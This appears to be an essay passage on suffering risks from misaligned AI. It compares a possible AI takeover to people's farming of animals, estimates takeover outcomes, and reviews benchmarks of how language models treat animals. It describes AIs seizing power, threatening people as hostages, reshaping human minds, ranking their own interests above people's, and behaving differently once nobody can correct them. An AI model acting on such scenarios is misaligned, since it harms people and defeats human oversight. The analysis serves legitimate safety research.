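A rough calculation shows how either an indifferent AI or a near-miss AI could cause more suffering. Suppose the indifferent AI uses a thousandth of its resources to run minds that suffer, the near-miss AI uses half, and each mind takes the same resources to run. The near-miss AI then has 500 times as many suffering minds, so it causes more suffering unless the indifferent AI's minds suffer more than 500 times as badly. If the indifferent AI's minds were in excruciating pain and the near-miss AI's were in disabling pain, someone who thought excruciating pain 3,000 times as bad as disabling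 pain would conclude that the indifferent AI causes six times as much suffering.

Tomasik raises a similar doubt in his essay on Reducing Suffering. An AI that tried to create happy minds and got them slightly wrong might still understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive or tortured. By contrast, nothing would stop a paperclip maker from simulating these agonies if the results were useful. Tomasik also suggests that many near-miss AIs would misunderstand what sentience is, and so create far fewer beings that can feel.

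People's treatment of animals only partly supports this doubt. European law forbids the worst experiments but each year allows hundreds of thousands of uses of animals that cause severe suffering. An inhibition against the worst suffering can be real and still fail to prevent a lot of very bad suffering.

There are also reasons to think near misses could be worse. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from such people might think it more important to prevent the dreams than the pain. They conclude that a small change to a recipe for utopia could produce much more suffering than an AI with completely alien goals. Tomasik likewise thinks that AIs close to the flipped-sign case, even if very unlikely, could be terrible enough to make near misses the greater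 danger, though he says he doesn't know enough about the subject to have a firm opinion.

An AI could also treat people very well while making other beings suffer, much as pet owners feed farm animals to a dog they love. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI that cares only about humans would be indifferent to any other minds it creates. It might entertain people with games full of characters that can feel, and players already kill thousands of characters in a single game.

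Widening the AI's concern to include animals might not solve the problem. Tomasik points out that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a person about 85 billion, so a computer might run 28 cow minds with the computing power needed for one human mind. If the AI tried to make these minds happy but made them suffer instead, a universe of cows would contain more suffering than a universe of people, at least for anyone who counts a cow as more than 1/28 of a person. He calls this a crude calculation, since the computing power needed to simulate a brain may not depend on its number of neurons.

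### How likely these outcomes are

The available estimates are tentative and mostly concern whether people would die. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. Soares expected people to die rather than be altered, but said he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence and might not go above 90 per cent. After arguing with Christiano, he thought there was a plausible case that the chance of an AI keeping people and warping them was 1 in 1,000 or more.

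Even a chance that small could account for most of the expected suffering of people. Suppose one takeover in a thousand leaves eight billion people with an hour of pain a day for a million years, and the rest kill everyone after a week of agony. The rare outcome contributes an average of 365,000 hours of pain per person, about 2,000 times as much as the common one. But the million years is invented, and Soares's figure was for people being warped, who might not suffer at all. The same multiplication would also make an indifferent AI look much worse if it had even a small chance of running trillions of suffering workers.

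Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for dealing well with people, so a goal that comes out wrong is much more likely to involve people than a random one would be. The probability would be far lower if goals were drawn at random, with each extra bit needed to describe a goal halving its chance. Describing conscious human beings surely takes more than 200 bits, so a goal about them would then have a chance of less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. Gloor wrote in 2016 that an uncontrolled AI's goals were unlikely to concern sentient beings directly unless its design imitated the brain. There is some reason to think this is less unlikely now, because AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human text.

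Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, has informally put the chance of a flipped-sign catastrophe at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. In Tomasik's calculation, building concern about suffering into an AI does more harm than good if that chance exceeds one in a million, and even the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, 1 in 300,000, is above that threshold. Assuming a worse default future raises the threshold to one in a hundred, about 300 times Kokotajlo's central estimate, so building in the concern would not be harmful on balance.

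## Where the comparison between animals and people fails

Kokotajlo's and Soares's estimates are guesses, since nobody has yet observed an AI more powerful than people. People's treatment of animals is well documented, but it differs from the AI case in several ways. Chickens can't talk, nobody trained farmers to be kind to them, and farmers have competitors and critics. Some of these differences improve the outlook for people, and others worsen it.

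### Needing the animal

People keep chickens in sheds because they can't yet make chicken meat as cheaply in any other way. According to one argument about s-risks, this suggests that among misaligned AIs strong enough to defeat humanity, the weaker ones would cause more suffering. A weaker AI would win slowly and by crude methods, so the fighting would last longer. Afterwards it would still need people for labour or experiments, and if training had left it with some distorted wish about people, it would have to use real ones to satisfy it. A much stronger AI could win in days and build whatever it wanted from scratch. If this is right, delaying an alignment failure has some value even when nobody can prevent it.

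The argument covers only cases where the AI wins. A weaker AI is more likely to lose, and a failed attempt might frighten governments into preventing the next one.

Meat substitutes are a fair test of how quickly greater ability removes the need to use animals, and so far the change has been slow. In 2013 the Dutch physiologist Mark Post presented a burger grown from cells, which had cost about €250,000 to make. By 2024 a team led by Yaakov Nahmias calculated that a factory with 50,000 litres of tanks could grow chicken for $6.20 a pound, about the price of organic chicken. Believer Meats, the company Nahmias founded, built a factory in North Carolina but closed at the end of 2025, soon after American regulators cleared its chicken for sale. The first cultivated chicken sold in a shop went on sale in Singapore in 2024. It was 3 per cent chicken cells and cost S$7.20 for 120 grams. By the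 end of 2025 seven American states had banned cultivated meat, some of them temporarily. Plant-based meat is much cheaper but has also struggled. Sales at Beyond Meat, its best-known maker, fell from $465 million in 2021 to $326 million in 2024.

Precision fermentation, in which companies give microbes the gene for an animal protein so that they produce it, has a better record. Diabetics once injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, and cheesemakers used rennet from the stomachs of calves. Microbes came to supply most insulin after 1982 and most of the rennet for American cheese after 1990. But slaughterhouses had supplied both as by-products of meat, so the change affected few animals.

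Greater ability can also lead people to use animals more before they stop using them. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps during the nineteenth century, yet whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth. Steamships and explosive harpoons let them catch faster species, and chemists had learned to turn the oil into margarine. Better technology also led to broiler sheds. The strongest AIs would probably have no use for human labour, as the argument about weaker AIs holds, but an AI could use people more for some time while becoming much more capable.

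That stage would probably be short for living people, and an AI would have little reason to breed more of them. A broiler chicken is ready for slaughter in 47 days, while a person takes about 15 years to grow into a worker, so an AI that needed human labour for a decade would use the eight billion people who already exist. Machines also need less sunlight. A person runs on about 100 watts of food, and crops store at most about 1 per cent of the sunlight they receive as food, so feeding one person takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that turned a fifth of that sunlight into electricity would supply 2,000 watts, and an electric walking robot typically needs a few hundred. These limits would not apply to digital copies of people, which an AI could duplicate in minutes.

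Some desires are for the real thing, and no substitute will satisfy them however capable the AI becomes. Many couples pay more for a mined diamond than for a laboratory-grown one that only instruments can tell apart, and no conservationist would accept a robot dotterel in place of a live one. An AI that had learned to want the approval of actual people, or the survival of the actual human species, would also reject substitutes. If an AI did accept them, a convincing copy of a person might suffer too.

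So people are safer than chickens from an AI that only wants what they can produce, at least if a quick death counts as safer than being farmed. They are no safer from an AI that wants people themselves.

### Speech

Danbury and colleagues had to offer lame chickens a choice of two feeds to find out whether they were in pain. People can say what hurts, so a small welfare weight can lead to more improvements for them. On the invented farm, the farmer with w = 0.1 adopted only reforms that cost him less than 0.1 units per day of pain avoided. If his birds could have told him which parts of their lives hurt most, he might have found several reforms below that limit. The farmer with w = 0 would have considered only complaints that affected the price of the meat.

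People can also offer something in return for better treatment, refuse to work, or fight. Enslaved people could do all of this, and slavery still lasted for thousands of years. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. They far outnumbered their owners and were just as clever, whereas people facing a superintelligence would be less clever than it and might not even outnumber it.

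People could still bargain with an AI that did everything better than they did, because it would have limited time and might leave some work to them. But people's pay might not be enough to live on. Horses could pull carts as well in 1960 as in 1910, but their work was no longer worth the hay they ate.

Because people understand language, words can make them suffer. A farmer can't control a flock by threatening it with what will happen next week, but an AI could keep a whole population afraid with threats it rarely had to carry out. People would also be more useful as hostages than farm animals are. If one AI cared about people and its rival didn't, the rival could threaten to hurt them to win concessions.

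Animals have gained some protection without speaking. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) draws on animal ethics, among other fields, to consider how a superintelligence that could feel might regard people. It describes concern for animals spreading from mammals to other vertebrates, and then to octopuses and arthropods, though with far weaker protection than people give one another. Concern spread because scientists found evidence that these animals could suffer, and enough people gave that evidence some weight. Speech would make such evidence much easier to provide, but it can't make people give it weight.

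### What developers train for

Natural selection favoured people who cared for their children and got on with their neighbours, and some of their concern for others extends to animals as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, select directly for how a system treats people.

In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a statement of the values it intends them to have, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people it deals with and others its actions affect, and to weigh the interests of non-human beings, but to give higher priority to not undermining human oversight. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are narrower, and instruct models not to act directly for humanity's benefit unless someone asks them to.

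Such statements are weak evidence about results, much as the description of a good-looking pug was. Training an AI to care about people makes it more likely to give their welfare a large weight, but also raises the risk of a near miss.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks developers can avoid much of this danger by building AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. He thinks such AIs can have rather strange motives and still be safe, though he accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI pushing very hard towards slightly wrong long-term goals would create a world of almost no value to people. He wrote his essay, a response to them, shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, and was speaking for himself.

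The refusal would apply to actions, whatever their results. An AI with a rule against lying, for example, would not lie today even if telling the truth meant telling five lies later, so it would have no reason to take control of the future to reduce the number of lies. Mistakes would then do less harm. If the AI's idea of lying is slightly wrong, it will sometimes say things that people consider lies, whereas the slightly wrong idea of happiness in Tomasik's example spoils every mind the AI makes.

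Carlsmith also thinks natural selection is a poor guide to what training will do. Selection couldn't make early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. An AI learns what honesty and helpfulness mean from human writing before its developers start shaping its behaviour, so they can train it to act on concepts it already has. He compares an AI with strange motives to a program that recognises cats in photographs, which makes some mistakes no person would make but is still reliable enough to use.

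He discusses several weaknesses in his proposal. Companies will want some AIs to pursue goals over years, such as earning money, and a rule against breaking the law gets in the way of that. A clever AI may find something equally harmful that the rule doesn't cover. Motives unlike people's are also harder to predict in a new situation. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down power when they are smarter than people and have strange drives. Another problem matters more for animals than for people. An AI that only follows instructions is only as kind as the people instructing it, and most of those people buy conventionally farmed chicken.

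Two experiments on small models suggest that developers can instil concern for others in a model and then accidentally remove it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on roughly 3,000 computer-written documents that associated good AI assistants with concern for sentient beings. It scored 77 per cent on 26 questions about animals, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The first model also became more compassionate towards humans, although the documents never mentioned them. But its advantage disappeared after about 5,000 examples of unrelated training. The comparison is imperfect because the documents contained about 27 times as much text as the answers.

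The second experiment changed the wording of passages about animal welfare one feature at a time. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports that nine of the ten features tested shifted the model's stance, and that concrete sensory description, such as a campaigner's account of a slaughterhouse, made it less favourable to animals. People may have little concern for animals, but that concern doesn't usually fade after a month spent learning something else.

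### The power to change people

In about half a century, breeders more than quadrupled the weight of meat chickens at 56 days old. Chickens can produce a new generation roughly every year, but people take about 25 years, so the same number of human generations would take more than a thousand years. An AI that could edit genes or rewrite a digital mind wouldn't have to wait for new generations.

Farmers can push a chicken's body only so far before it dies. An AI that could repair any injury, or restore a mind from a backup, could keep people alive in conditions that would otherwise kill them. It could also change what people want until they stopped complaining, which would remove the advantage that speech gives them over animals.

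The same power could let an AI end suffering while giving up very little. Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, has felt almost no pain or anxiety in her life, and in 2019 doctors traced this to two changes in her genes. Suppose an AI could make a similar change by giving up 1 unit of whatever it values, and so spare someone 50 years of daily pain. It would give up about 0.00005 units per day of pain, compared with 0.2 for the reform on the invented farm. Even an extremely small welfare weight would be enough for the AI to make the change, but with a weight of zero it would have no reason to give up anything. The AI also wouldn't make the change if it needed the pain for an experiment, or if it valued human nature as it is.

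Philosophers have long argued about hens that are born blind, which cope better than sighted hens in crowded cages because they peck one another less. Breeding blind hens deliberately could reduce suffering, but most people find the idea repellent because it adapts the hen to the cage. An AI that cared only about people's pain might similarly adapt people to bad conditions, which many of them would not welcome.

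I think this difference widens the range of outcomes most. It makes a small but genuine concern for people's welfare far more effective than a farmer's concern for animals, and it removes the physical limits on what an AI without that concern could do.

### Rivals and reformers

Farm animals suffer partly because a farmer who treats them better loses money to one who doesn't. An AI that controlled everything would have no competitors, so if it gave people's welfare enough weight to want a reform, it could carry it out.

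But rulers without rivals have often shown very little concern for the people under them. Leopold II of Belgium personally ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908, and his agents forced people to collect rubber and killed or maimed many who brought in too little. His victims could speak and were of his own species. Belgium took the territory from him after missionaries, journalists and campaigners publicised the abuses and foreign governments put pressure on Belgium. An AI that ruled the whole world would face no pressure from foreign governments.

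Suppose that three in ten of the AIs people might build would give enough weight to people's interests to treat them well. If a single AI takes over, there is a 30 per cent chance that everyone is treated well and a 70 per cent chance that nobody is. If ten AIs share power and compete, about three of them would start out kind, but they may lose ground to the others, like farmers who pay more to raise slower-growing chickens. On these assumptions, a single AI looks slightly better on average.

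The calculation ignores what can happen later. The European Union eventually banned battery cages because campaigners could persuade voters, and voters could bind every farmer at once. Competing AIs might similarly agree on minimum standards, or they might threaten one another with something worse. Voters could not change the goals of a single AI that protected them. If that AI caused suffering from the start, the suffering could continue for as long as the AI lasted, and Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk requires suffering on that scale.

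### One species of farmer

Thousands of cultures have kept animals, but they aren't thousands of independent pieces of evidence, because the farmers all had human minds and copied one another. Today two companies, Aviagen and Cobb, supply most of the world's breeding stock for chickens raised for meat, so sheds in Brazil and Thailand may hold nearly identical birds. If people had been a little kinder, or a little less fond of meat, the evidence would be different everywhere.

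Ants provide a partial check from outside our own species, because some species herd aphids for the sugary liquid that aphids excrete. The ants drive off ladybirds, but they also eat some of the aphids and bite the wings off others. Thomas Oliver and colleagues (2007) found that chemicals in ants' footprints make aphids walk more slowly, which helps to keep them in the colony's territory. Nobody thinks that ants care how an aphid feels, if it feels anything. So at least one other kind of animal uses animals without giving any weight to their welfare. However, the near-miss argument depends most on partial concern of the sort that pug owners and conservationists have, which is known only in people.

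Language models are the closest parallel to humans, because they can describe another being's interests and decide whether to respect them. Researchers have been testing how these models treat animals.

### How language models treat animals

AnimalHarmBench, by Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues (2025), assessed models' written answers to questions about animals, including some from Reddit. *Speciesism in AI*, by Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), gave 17 models 1,003 remarks by imaginary users, such as one praising a new pigskin jacket. On average the models recognised 86 per cent of the remarks as discriminating against animals but judged only 34 per cent morally wrong. They condemned remarks about fur most often (49 per cent) and remarks about meat least often (28 per cent), which roughly matches Western opinion.

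Unlike these tests, which measure what models say, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured what nine models did when they controlled tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, usually using 2 units of fuel. No tractor ran out of fuel, so models gave up very little by sparing animals, and the model that harvested the most of its own corn killed only three animals in 712 encounters. All nine models avoided nearly every rock, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the choice.

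The researchers used two briefings, neither of which mentioned how to treat animals. In one, they told the crew that its score would depend partly on whether it behaved as a moral agent, but didn't explain what that meant. The other didn't mention morality. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over the animal. The ninth, Claude Sonnet 5, did so 17.8 per cent of the time under the first briefing, but a technical fault spoiled its results under the second.

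| Model | Briefing mentions morality (%) | Briefing doesn't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Small | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8 | 98.8 |

When told to act morally, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a moral agent would spend 2 units of fuel to avoid hurting a pig. Without that instruction, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". Even with the instruction, concern for the animals was easily weakened. Adding a short section on how to operate the tractor raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over animals from about 4 per cent to 39 per cent, though other text of the same length made no difference. Some models drove over animals even when going around took no extra fuel.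 An attentive farmer who gave any weight to the animals' welfare would have gone around.

All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and their co-authors suspect that the models were protecting the farm's property, although they note that some of the wild species, such as mice, are pests. If the models were protecting property, the pigs were safer because someone had a use for them.

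Models also did badly when acting for customers. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on booking outings for people who hadn't mentioned animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7 per cent of the time, and the two worst 19 per cent. But the researchers had written the harmful option to be the closest match to the customer's request, so a low score may reflect obedience as much as lack of concern. They don't yet know what human travel agents would have booked. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the prompt presented the agent as working for a travel company that valued people, animals and places.

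The scores also varied with the activity. On average, the models avoided the harmful option 83 per cent of the time when the request could lead to swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii, but only 2 per cent of the time when it could lead to a camel ride in Morocco. They tended to do better on activities where a larger share of public discussion concerned the animals' welfare, though with only thirteen scenarios the pattern is far from certain. It suggests models learn from people which kinds of harm to object to. If so, their choices are not independent of human attitudes, and the evidence still comes from only one species.

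Only a few results concern people directly. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that seven models nearly always saved one person over as many as 100 dogs or pigs from a sinking boat. When the models chose who should get life-saving medicine, however, they were indifferent between a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities, five of the seven favoured it, whereas people in an earlier study had favoured the human. An AI that used the same rule and judged itself more mentally able than people would rank its own interests above theirs. But answers about one dose of medicine are weak evidence that an AI would do this, and the question drew attention to mental ability, which may have pushed the models towards using it.

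*Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred language models' values from many choices between outcomes. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States. They also implied that it valued the wellbeing of other AI agents more than that of some humans, although a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. These values may not be very stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes in five deployment contexts and found that the context changed the preferences.

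Models' preferences may not guide much of their behaviour either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared 8,400 pairs of pieces of work by models. In each pair, one piece was linked to an outcome that the model ranked high, such as saving many people, and the other to an outcome that it ranked low. The models did no better work for the outcomes they seemed to prefer.

The tests are decent evidence that today's models will ignore an animal's interests when their instructions don't mention morality. They are very weak evidence of how a powerful AI would treat people. The models had no lasting use for the animals, and people wrote all of the models' instructions. Developers have also put far more work into training models to treat people well than to treat pigs well, so a model that runs over a pig might still stop for a child. But it might stop only because its training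 rewarded stopping for children, and it might behave differently once nobody could correct it. Researchers could at least put a person in the simulated field, with the same fuel prices and briefing, though a model might well guess that it was being tested.
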